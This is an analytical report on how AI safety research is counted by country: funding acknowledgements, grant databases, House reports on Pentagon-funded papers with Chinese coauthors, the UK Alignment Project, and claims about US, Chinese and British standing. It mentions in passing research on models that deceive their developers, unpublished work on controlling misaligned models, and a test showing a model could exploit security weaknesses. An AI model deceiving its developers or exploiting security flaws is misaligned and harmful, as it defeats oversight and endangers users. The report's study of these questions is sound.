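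OpenAlex takes grant records directly from funders, which may put China at a disadvantage. As of March 2026, it had 35 such sources. Kramer's list of these funders includes the NSF, the US Department of Defense, the German Research Foundation and Japan's main science agency, but no Chinese funder.

Funding acknowledgements are hard to collect from preprints and conference papers, whatever the country. Kramer and de Jonge found that OpenAlex had processed the full text of 78% of the articles that were free on a publisher's website, but just 7% of those free only in a repository. If OpenAlex treats arXiv like other repositories, it will miss many of the acknowledgements in AI safety preprints. Some preprints have no acknowledgement at all. The main machine learning conferences review papers anonymously, so authors leave the statement out of the version they submit, and may post much the same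 text on arXiv.

Company money is the largest gap in funding acknowledgements. An AI company pays its researchers' salaries and computing bills, so they have no grant to acknowledge. Strauss and colleagues counted 383 safety papers with an author at one of five leading AI companies, and a search of acknowledgements could miss the company's support for nearly all of them. All five companies are American or American-owned, so the omission lowers the American total most. An analyst can correct much of this by treating a company affiliation as evidence that the company paid.

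Philanthropy matters more in AI safety than in most of computer science. Open Philanthropy, an American funder, funded about $12 million of technical work on alignment and oversight in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Some philanthropic money reaches researchers through fellowships or general support for a nonprofit, and their papers may not mention it.

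Chinese philanthropy is even harder to trace. EconoTimes reports an estimate that Chinese charities received 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research. It gives no separate figure for AI safety. Foreign nonprofits must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects has to pass through the partner's bank account. If researchers acknowledge only the partner, the foreign money will appear to be Chinese.

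### What machine learning papers acknowledge

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used Scopus data to study the funders of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Of the papers published from 2018 to 2022, 61% had a recorded funder. Companies had funded 10% of the papers, and another 51% had only public or nonprofit funders. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

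Gnewuch and Ruas describe the Scopus data as a lower bound because authors sometimes forget to mention support, and because companies also help with computing, datasets and access to models. They suggest that the fall after 2020 may mean companies were publishing elsewhere rather than paying for less research.

Differences between conferences also suggest that many acknowledgements are missing. At ICLR and ICML, the two machine learning conferences in the study, 53% of papers had no recorded funder, compared with 27% at AAAI and IJCAI, the two general AI conferences. Machine learning research is expensive, so it seems unlikely that twice the share of its papers had no outside support. Poorer records, or more authors whose employers paid for everything, could explain much of the difference. NeurIPS isn't in the study because Gnewuch and Ruas couldn't find it in their copy of Scopus.

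Searching the papers themselves gives a higher figure for companies. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched the text of 10,772 papers published from 2015 to 2019 at NeurIPS, ICML and the computer vision conference CVPR. Among papers whose authors all appeared to work at universities, 15% to 20% mentioned a company in the acknowledgements. Only three of the 10,772 papers contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement.

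The two studies cover different conferences and years, so the gap between 10% and 15–20% doesn't measure how much Scopus misses. Hagendorff and Meding searched for company names, so their count would also include papers that thank a company for donated hardware or an employee for comments on a draft. Donated hardware may count as funding, depending on the question, but comments on a draft don't.

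Neither study separates AI safety or adversarial robustness from other research. The closest evidence for safety is the full-text search described earlier, which linked about a quarter of the safety papers at three conferences to a known safety organisation or funder. That search counted authors' employers and funders together, and it would find a state agency such as the NSFC only if the agency was on the list of names. Anyone recording authors' countries from those papers could also copy the acknowledgements with little extra work.

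### Papers that thank the Pentagon

The best-known policy claims based on funding acknowledgements come from the US House of Representatives. In *CCP on the Quad* (2024), Republican staff of two House committees reported that, over about a decade, more than 8,800 publications had both Department of Defense support and a coauthor at a Chinese institution. According to a footnote, the staff identified the funding from the publications themselves, and the department usually funds a researcher, who then works with others.

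The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Fox in the Henhouse* followed in September 2025. It found about 1,400 such papers from June 2023 to June 2025, linked to more than 300 defence grants. Just over half had a coauthor at an organisation that the committee connects to China's defence industry. The committee used data from Dimensions, then investigated the Chinese organisations and coauthors, mostly through Chinese-language sources.

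Accounts of the same report give different figures. The Independent's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* (2025), an Associated Press story, gives about 700 grants worth over $2.5 billion. In a later speech, *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*, committee chairman John Moolenaar put the number of papers at about 2,400.

The $2.5 billion appears to be the full value of the grants that supported the 1,400 publications, rather than the amount spent on these papers. The committee's press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), describes the publications as "totaling more than $2.5 billion in taxpayer funding", which would be about $1.8 million per paper. But a large grant can support dozens of papers over several years, and perhaps only one of them has a Chinese coauthor. The committee also notes that many of the grants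 began before the period it studied.

The number of papers is more reliable but still approximate. In the check by Dalsgaard and colleagues, 14% of the funders listed in Dimensions were wrong, and 40% of the real ones were missing. If those rates apply to defence funding, the count includes some papers the Pentagon didn't support and misses a larger number that it did.

The committee's broader claim is that China gains military advantages from this research. A Pentagon funding acknowledgement and a Chinese affiliation on the same paper show that researchers with Pentagon support worked with researchers in China. They don't show that the money went to China, or what either side learned. The committee relies on case studies to support its broader claim, and these have to be judged separately.

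COGR, an association of American research universities, reports two objections to such counts. Joint papers alone don't show how close a collaboration was, and a listed affiliation may not be where the author worked during the research. The second is sound for individual cases but less convincing as an explanation for all 700 or so papers with defence-linked coauthors, since most researchers don't change jobs between doing the work and publishing it.

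These counts have had political consequences. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) notes that Moolenaar cited the committee's investigations in arguing for the SAFE Research Act, which would bar federal science funding for researchers who collaborate with certain foreign organisations. Two publishers' associations, STM and AAP (2025), objected that the bill treated publishing together as presumptive evidence of collaboration with hostile entities. The Act was no longer in the annual defence bill by December 2025, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025).

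A more recent House report, on NASA, makes a narrower claim. American law restricts NASA from working directly with China, and the committee looked for papers that acknowledge NASA funding and list coauthors only from Chinese institutions. Ropes & Gray's *US House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026) quotes the report's conclusion that each case is "a potential compliance concern that warrants further review". This is a good use of acknowledgements because someone has to check the grant and the work before drawing a conclusion.

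### Grant records and the Alignment Project

Grant records avoid some of these problems because they come from the funder. They often give an amount and dates, and they include projects that haven't produced a paper. OpenAlex's *Awards* describes about 17 million grant records. Some list the sum, the lead investigator and the institution, while others have little more than a funder and a grant number. OpenAlex leaves amounts in their original currencies, so anyone adding them up has to convert them first. It may also show no papers for a grant that produced several, if it couldn't match them to the grant.

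The Alignment Project shows both the value and the limits of grant records. The UK AI Security Institute leads the fund, which supports research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the fund in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026, it had grown to £27 million and awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

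A count by affiliation gives Britain no credit for the foreign projects it funds unless their papers have a coauthor at a British institution. Acknowledgements could show Britain's support, but only after the papers appear, which may take a year or more. Grant records could show it immediately.

Some of the £27 million came from outside Britain. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and other backers include Canadian public bodies, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the American philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. It would therefore be wrong to count the full amount as British government spending, although it is reasonable to say that Britain organised the funding.

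The Canadian grants are especially hard to assign. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects that belong to the Alignment Project but receive their money through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. Two are at Amii, an AI institute in Alberta (Amii, 2026). The researchers might thank CIFAR, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Alignment Project, the British institute that leads it, or all four. Depending on the wording, software could credit the same grant to Canada, Britain or both. If CIFAR and the British institute each publish a record of the grant, adding the two would count the money twice.

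At its launch, the programme offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon, and investment from private venture funds. Any total that includes the credits depends on how Amazon prices them, and venture investment isn't comparable with a grant because it buys a share of a company.

Official sources describe even the fund's total differently. In its February announcement, the government said that £27 million "will now be made available" through the fund, with a second round to come. The UK AI Security Institute, which runs the programme's website, says there that the first round awarded over £27 million. To compare countries, an analyst would need to know how much researchers have received and in which years.

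### From papers to spending

Even a complete set of acknowledgements wouldn't show how much each country spends. Suppose one funder spends £1 million on a large experiment that leads to two papers, and another spends £1 million on fellowships that lead to 20. A count of papers makes the second look ten times as generous. If a paper lists three funders, each gets credit for the paper, whether it paid for a whole laboratory or a single flight.

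National totals have to come from budgets, grant records and spending surveys. Dalsgaard and colleagues mention two American surveys of research spending by universities and businesses. The surveys include salaries and other costs that acknowledgements leave out, but they don't link the money to papers, so they can't show which spending led to AI safety research.

Acknowledgements are better suited to questions about particular funders or papers, such as whether a government agency has supported any work on adversarial robustness, or which funders appear together on joint American and Chinese papers. Since the better databases are usually right about the funders they list but miss many others, an analyst who has checked the matches can report the result as a minimum. For example, the analyst could report that at least 40 of 200 papers had support from a British funder, but not that Britain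 paid for a fifth of the research.

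## Which claims about national research capacity hold up?

A country's research capacity is what its researchers could find out if they needed to. Papers are only one product of that capacity, and some of the organisations with the most capacity publish little. A company with a hundred people testing its models adds nothing to its country's publication count if none of them writes a paper.

### What paper counts leave out

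*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) searched company websites and arXiv for papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and found 80 from January 2022 to July 2024. Assuming their output grew steadily, American organisations published roughly 5,800 safety papers in the same months under ETO's much broader definition. Even allowing for the different definitions, a paper count gives very little weight to three companies that build some of the most advanced models.

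Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies may not publish safety research because it can also make a model more capable, so the results may help competitors or foreign governments. They also suggest that researchers may not want to write a paper.

Some subjects are riskier to publish than others. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability fairly harmless, but attackers could use some robustness research to get around a company's defences. Delaney and colleagues found 19 papers on interpretability, ten on robustness and none on controlling models that may not share their developer's aims. The companies may have done no work on control, or may have kept it private.

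Outsiders also can't study the strongest systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public, and know about safety problems they don't disclose. Governments keep some work private too. The United States now runs a classified process for benchmarking models, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*.

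The papers that do appear vary widely in influence. In ETO's AI safety table, Google has 363 papers and the Technical University of Munich has 340. Google's papers average 199.5 citations and Munich's 27.5, so Google's have nearly eight times as many in total. Google ranks seventh by number of papers, but first among the top ten organisations by total citations. Citations don't measure capacity either, because a few famous papers can greatly raise an average.

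ETO tells users not to rely on its Research Almanac alone to decide which countries are "ahead" or "behind". It says published research is only one part of a country's activity, which also includes turning technology into products and building organisations that can govern it.

### The case for counting anyway

Without counts, people tend to rely on impressions, which are harder to check. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, describes China's AI safety ecosystem as "far less mature" than America's. That may be right, but someone who disagrees has no figures to recalculate.

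Publications are public, and an analyst can apply the same rule to every country and year. ETO believes its corpus includes the large majority of published research in English. ETO's counts have serious faults, but outsiders could find many of them because ETO publishes its figures and explains its method.

Papers are also useful for finding neglected subjects. Delaney and colleagues combined their count of papers with an analysis of what companies gain from each kind of research, such as a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation or a more useful product. They concluded that three subjects might progress slowly without outside funding, including the safety of systems in which several AIs interact. That conclusion doesn't depend on which country published the most.

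Paper counts are good evidence of a country's open research but weak evidence of its total capacity. They are least reliable for the countries with the largest AI companies and the most secret government work.

### How the figures reached policy debates

ETO gave its first AI safety figures to the news site Semafor in 2024, before publishing them. Semafor reported that safety made up 2% of AI research worldwide, 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones. It mentioned that ETO's definition was broad, that companies keep much of their work private, and that OpenAI didn't appear as a major contributor. It then argued that politicians would probably achieve more by funding basic AI research than by passing a comprehensive AI law. The 2% figure can't support that argument because it doesn't measure the effects of either policy.

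Other coverage was less careful. ETO had written that Chinese organisations were less prevalent in safety than in other AI research, but that China was still second in the world. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) summarised this as the United States leading "with China lagging behind". ETO had encouraged this simplification by saying in its own summary that American schools and companies "lead the field". The DailyAI article also changed "only 2%" to "less than 2%".

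The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) states that 64.5% of "notable" AI models in 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. These figures come from the AI Index, which uses a list from Epoch AI. A model can qualify for the list through record performance, more than 1,000 citations, historical significance, over a million monthly users or a training cost above $1 million. The figures therefore show where developers build influential AI, but not where researchers work on making it safe.

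The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), which scores 40 countries on their readiness for AI safety, ranks countries differently. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who also directs a safety institute in Beijing, signed its introduction. The index takes papers from DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and identifies the safety papers with DeepSeek-R1, a language model from China, and keywords from the first *International AI Safety Report*.

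The index ranks China first with 9,521 papers (28.8%) and the United States second with 9,319 (28.1%). These shares are percentages of the papers credited to the 40 countries, so the index has no row for papers without a country. The method notes explain how the team selected the papers but not how it assigned them to countries.

### "Safety is about 2% of AI research"

In both its first and second releases, ETO reported that its classifier labelled about 2% of the AI papers in its corpus as safety research. Its current tables imply about 3%, because they contain about 56,000 safety papers and, judging by the American count and share, roughly 1.9 million AI papers.

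*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) had already given a figure of about 2%, but only for papers at top machine learning venues. The two figures probably match by coincidence, and together they make the claim look better established than it is.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, the three-conference classification described earlier, shows that the share at major conferences has since grown quickly. Silva and Oduro found a similar rise, from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, with a jump from 1.5% to 4.0% between 2023 and 2024. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper about people losing skills to AI, used a wider definition of safety and looked only at research on generative AI. It put safety at about 9% of those papers in 2022 and 12% in 2025.

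| Source | Papers covered | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| ETO, first release | AI papers in English, 2017–2022 | about 2% |
| ETO, current tables | AI papers in English, 2019–2024 | about 3% |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences, 2025 | 6.4% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | ICLR and ICML, 2026 | 8.3% |
| *Brainrot* | Generative AI papers at leading conferences, 2025 | about 12% |

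Classifier errors affect this claim, but missing countries don't. If ETO's classifier wrongly labeled 1% of non-safety AI papers as safety research, it would add about 18,000 papers, or a third of the safety total.

The 2% figure was a reasonable estimate for AI research as a whole up to 2023, but it is now out of date and far too low for the leading conferences. It was never an estimate of the share of money or staff that goes to safety.

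### "The United States leads"

ETO's count for 2019 to 2024 supports this claim, with 1.75 American papers for every Chinese one. Weighting the papers by citations increases the ratio to about 2.4.

A different definition of AI safety could reverse the order, since China leads in adversarial robustness. The *Global Index for AI Safety* may put China ahead for a similar reason. Its second-largest category is privacy and data security, most of which ETO leaves out, and its fourth-largest is adversarial security. But China leads the index by only 202 papers, or about 2%, so a small change in method could reverse that order too.

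A six-year total can hide a change of leader near the end of the period. Judging by ETO's growth rates, the American lead over China had shrunk to about 18% by 2024. If both countries' output kept growing at those rates, China would have moved ahead in 2025, with about 2,900 papers to America's 2,770. This is only a projection, and some of China's measured growth may come from better records.

The United States published the most English-language safety papers from 2019 to 2024, on a broad definition, but it is uncertain whether it still publishes the most each year. Its lead is probably larger in research on the most advanced models, because American companies build most of the notable ones and much of their work is missing from the counts. For example, 74 safety papers in the conference classification have OpenAI authors and 51 have Anthropic authors, yet neither company is among the ten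 with the most papers in ETO's table, where Germany's Robert Bosch has 93.

### "China lags"

The claim that China does less on AI safety can mean that it publishes fewer safety papers, that it devotes a smaller share of its AI research to safety, or that its companies and institutions do less to manage risks. Each interpretation needs different evidence.

"Lags" is a poor description of China's position in AI safety research by number of papers. China ranks second in ETO's table and first in the *Global Index for AI Safety*, and Concordia AI's counts also show rapid growth.

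The figures in Semafor's report support the second meaning better. Among papers from 2017 to 2021, safety made up 5% of American AI research and 1% of Chinese. Even allowing for rounding, the American share was at least three times as large. For China's share to actually be larger, ETO's classifier would have to detect Chinese safety papers less than a third as often as American ones. Differences in wording between the two countries' papers probably aren't enough to cause that. But the figures are old, and China's output of safety papers more than quadrupled between 2019 and 2024.

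Claims that use the third meaning rest on judgement. AI Frontiers reports that China's new national safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website in 2025. Seventeen Chinese AI companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, but DeepSeek did not join a second round. None of the Chinese companies that signed an earlier set of international commitments had fulfilled them, although compliance was patchy elsewhere too.

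AI Frontiers also describes signs of progress. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the most serious risks and tested Chinese and foreign models against it. Before that, Chinese researchers had done little work on dangers such as models that deceive their developers.

China probably lagged in testing and managing the risks of advanced models in 2025, but paper counts can neither confirm nor refute that.

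### "The United Kingdom is a leading centre"

In January 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, said that the country had provided global leadership on AI safety.

Paper counts give limited support to claims about the United Kingdom's research capacity. The country ranks fourth in ETO's table, with 4% of all papers, and third among the most cited tenth of papers, with 6%. It also ranks fourth in the *Global Index for AI Safety*, 44 papers behind Germany. Small errors could change its position in any of these rankings, especially because Google DeepMind has researchers in both the United Kingdom and the United States.

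Britain comes second overall in the same index, with 74.6 points to America's 76.0 and China's 72.7. The overall score also includes measures such as laws, national safety institutes and participation in international agreements, so it is not a research ranking.

The better evidence of national research capacity is the work and influence of the UK AI Security Institute, almost none of which would show up in a paper count. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models before their release and with bringing skilled researchers into government. Ten other countries have set up similar organisations, often with British help, and Shanghai AI Lab used the institute's testing software, Inspect, for its own evaluations.

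The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, says foreign governments are interested too. In Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), she said their interest followed the institute's April test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. A minister has an obvious reason to say so, and the foreign institutes and the use of Inspect are stronger evidence.

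Britain is a leading centre for government testing of advanced AI and a middle-sized producer of papers. Its position in testing could change quickly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it depends on their goodwill. If the main American companies stopped cooperating, Britain would lose much of its capacity while its paper count stayed the same.

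### Why a paper means less than it used to

AI tools have made papers easier to write, and their use is growing faster in some countries than in others. Liu and colleagues estimated the share of AI-generated sentences in more than two million biomedical papers. Between 2021 and 2024, the share rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in papers from non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7% to 17.1% in papers from English-speaking countries. Between 2021–2022 and 2023–2024, the average share rose by 10.2 percentage points in China and 3.5 in the Netherlands, where people generally speak very good English.

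Researchers whose use of AI grew most also published slightly more papers afterwards, though AI may not have caused the increase. This link was stronger in non-English-speaking countries. The increase could be larger in AI safety than in biomedicine, because researchers with earlier experience of AI research increased their use of AI more than others did.

AI could raise China's count by helping Chinese researchers write more papers, or by helping them publish in English what they would once have published only in Chinese. The second would raise China's total in ETO's table even if they did no more research. That wouldn't necessarily make the table worse, since ETO previously missed much of this research, but part of China's measured growth would come from the change of language.

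In October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month after monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years. It described the limit as a stopgap in response to AI. If the number of papers can double that fast, a country's output can grow much faster than its number of capable researchers.

The limit could also affect country comparisons, because large groups can divide their submissions among members while a researcher working alone can't. ETO uses arXiv as one of its sources, so a drop in one country's preprints after October 2026 might reflect the limit rather than a decline in research.

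### Counting people instead

One alternative is to count researchers. In Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang used AI tools to work out where more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025 had studied and where they worked.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
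| Authors working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Share of Chinese-origin researchers working in China | 57% | 69% |

In 2025, Chinese-origin researchers, meaning those with an undergraduate degree from China, made up 57% of the authors, compared with 13% for those with American undergraduate degrees. The United States still gained a net 2,145 researchers from abroad, while China lost 1,729.

Counting researchers, unlike counting papers, can show which country trained each person as well as where they work. It should also reduce the effect of AI writing tools, at least if each person counts once no matter how many papers they write.

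The main problem remains that the study includes only researchers who publish at NeurIPS. Google ranked first among institutions in 2022, and Peking University ranked first in 2025. Google may have dropped partly because it now publishes less, not because its researchers became less capable. The earlier edition also used a much smaller random sample, so the change since 2022 is less certain than the 2025 figures.

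A country's measured share also depends on whether a study counts affiliations or authors. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues counted affiliations and credited all upper-middle-income countries together, including China, with 29% of the NeurIPS 2025 papers they could place. Ma and Yang credit China alone with 41% of authors. Large Chinese teams could explain part of the gap, because they add many authors but only one affiliation. Missing affiliations could also contribute, as could the treatment of Hong Kong, which the World Bank classes separately as high-income.

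The talent study covers all of AI, so it can't show which countries lead in safety. A similar study could start with the people who wrote the 2,328 safety papers from the three conferences, then add staff at AI companies, government institutes and nonprofits who rarely publish. It should also include training programmes such as MATS, a fellowship for new safety researchers that a table of universities and companies could easily miss. MATS led 48 of the 2,328 papers, more than any other organisation in the classification.

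### What a country claim should state

Anyone who publishes a claim about a country's safety research should give five facts:

- **The database**, because ETO's corpus and DBLP put different countries first.
- **The date**, meaning both the years of the papers and when someone took the figures from the database. ETO's figures for the same years changed after it updated its software.
- **The definition**, preferably with a list of the papers. There is no authoritative journal of AI safety and no single category for it in the main repositories, according to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, so readers can't assume a standard meaning.
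- **The counting rule**, because whole and fractional counting can put countries in a different order.
- **The unknown share**, meaning the percentage of papers with no country. If the source doesn't give it, the claim should say so.

A claim about capacity also needs evidence from outside the database, such as staff numbers, budgets, computing power or access to unreleased models. A claim about papers alone could read: "In November 2026, ETO's Research Almanac included about 56,000 English-language papers from 2019 to 2024 on AI safety, broadly defined. Of these, 21% had an author at an American organisation and 12% had one at a Chinese organisation. Joint papers count for both countries, and ETO does not report how many papers have no country recorded."
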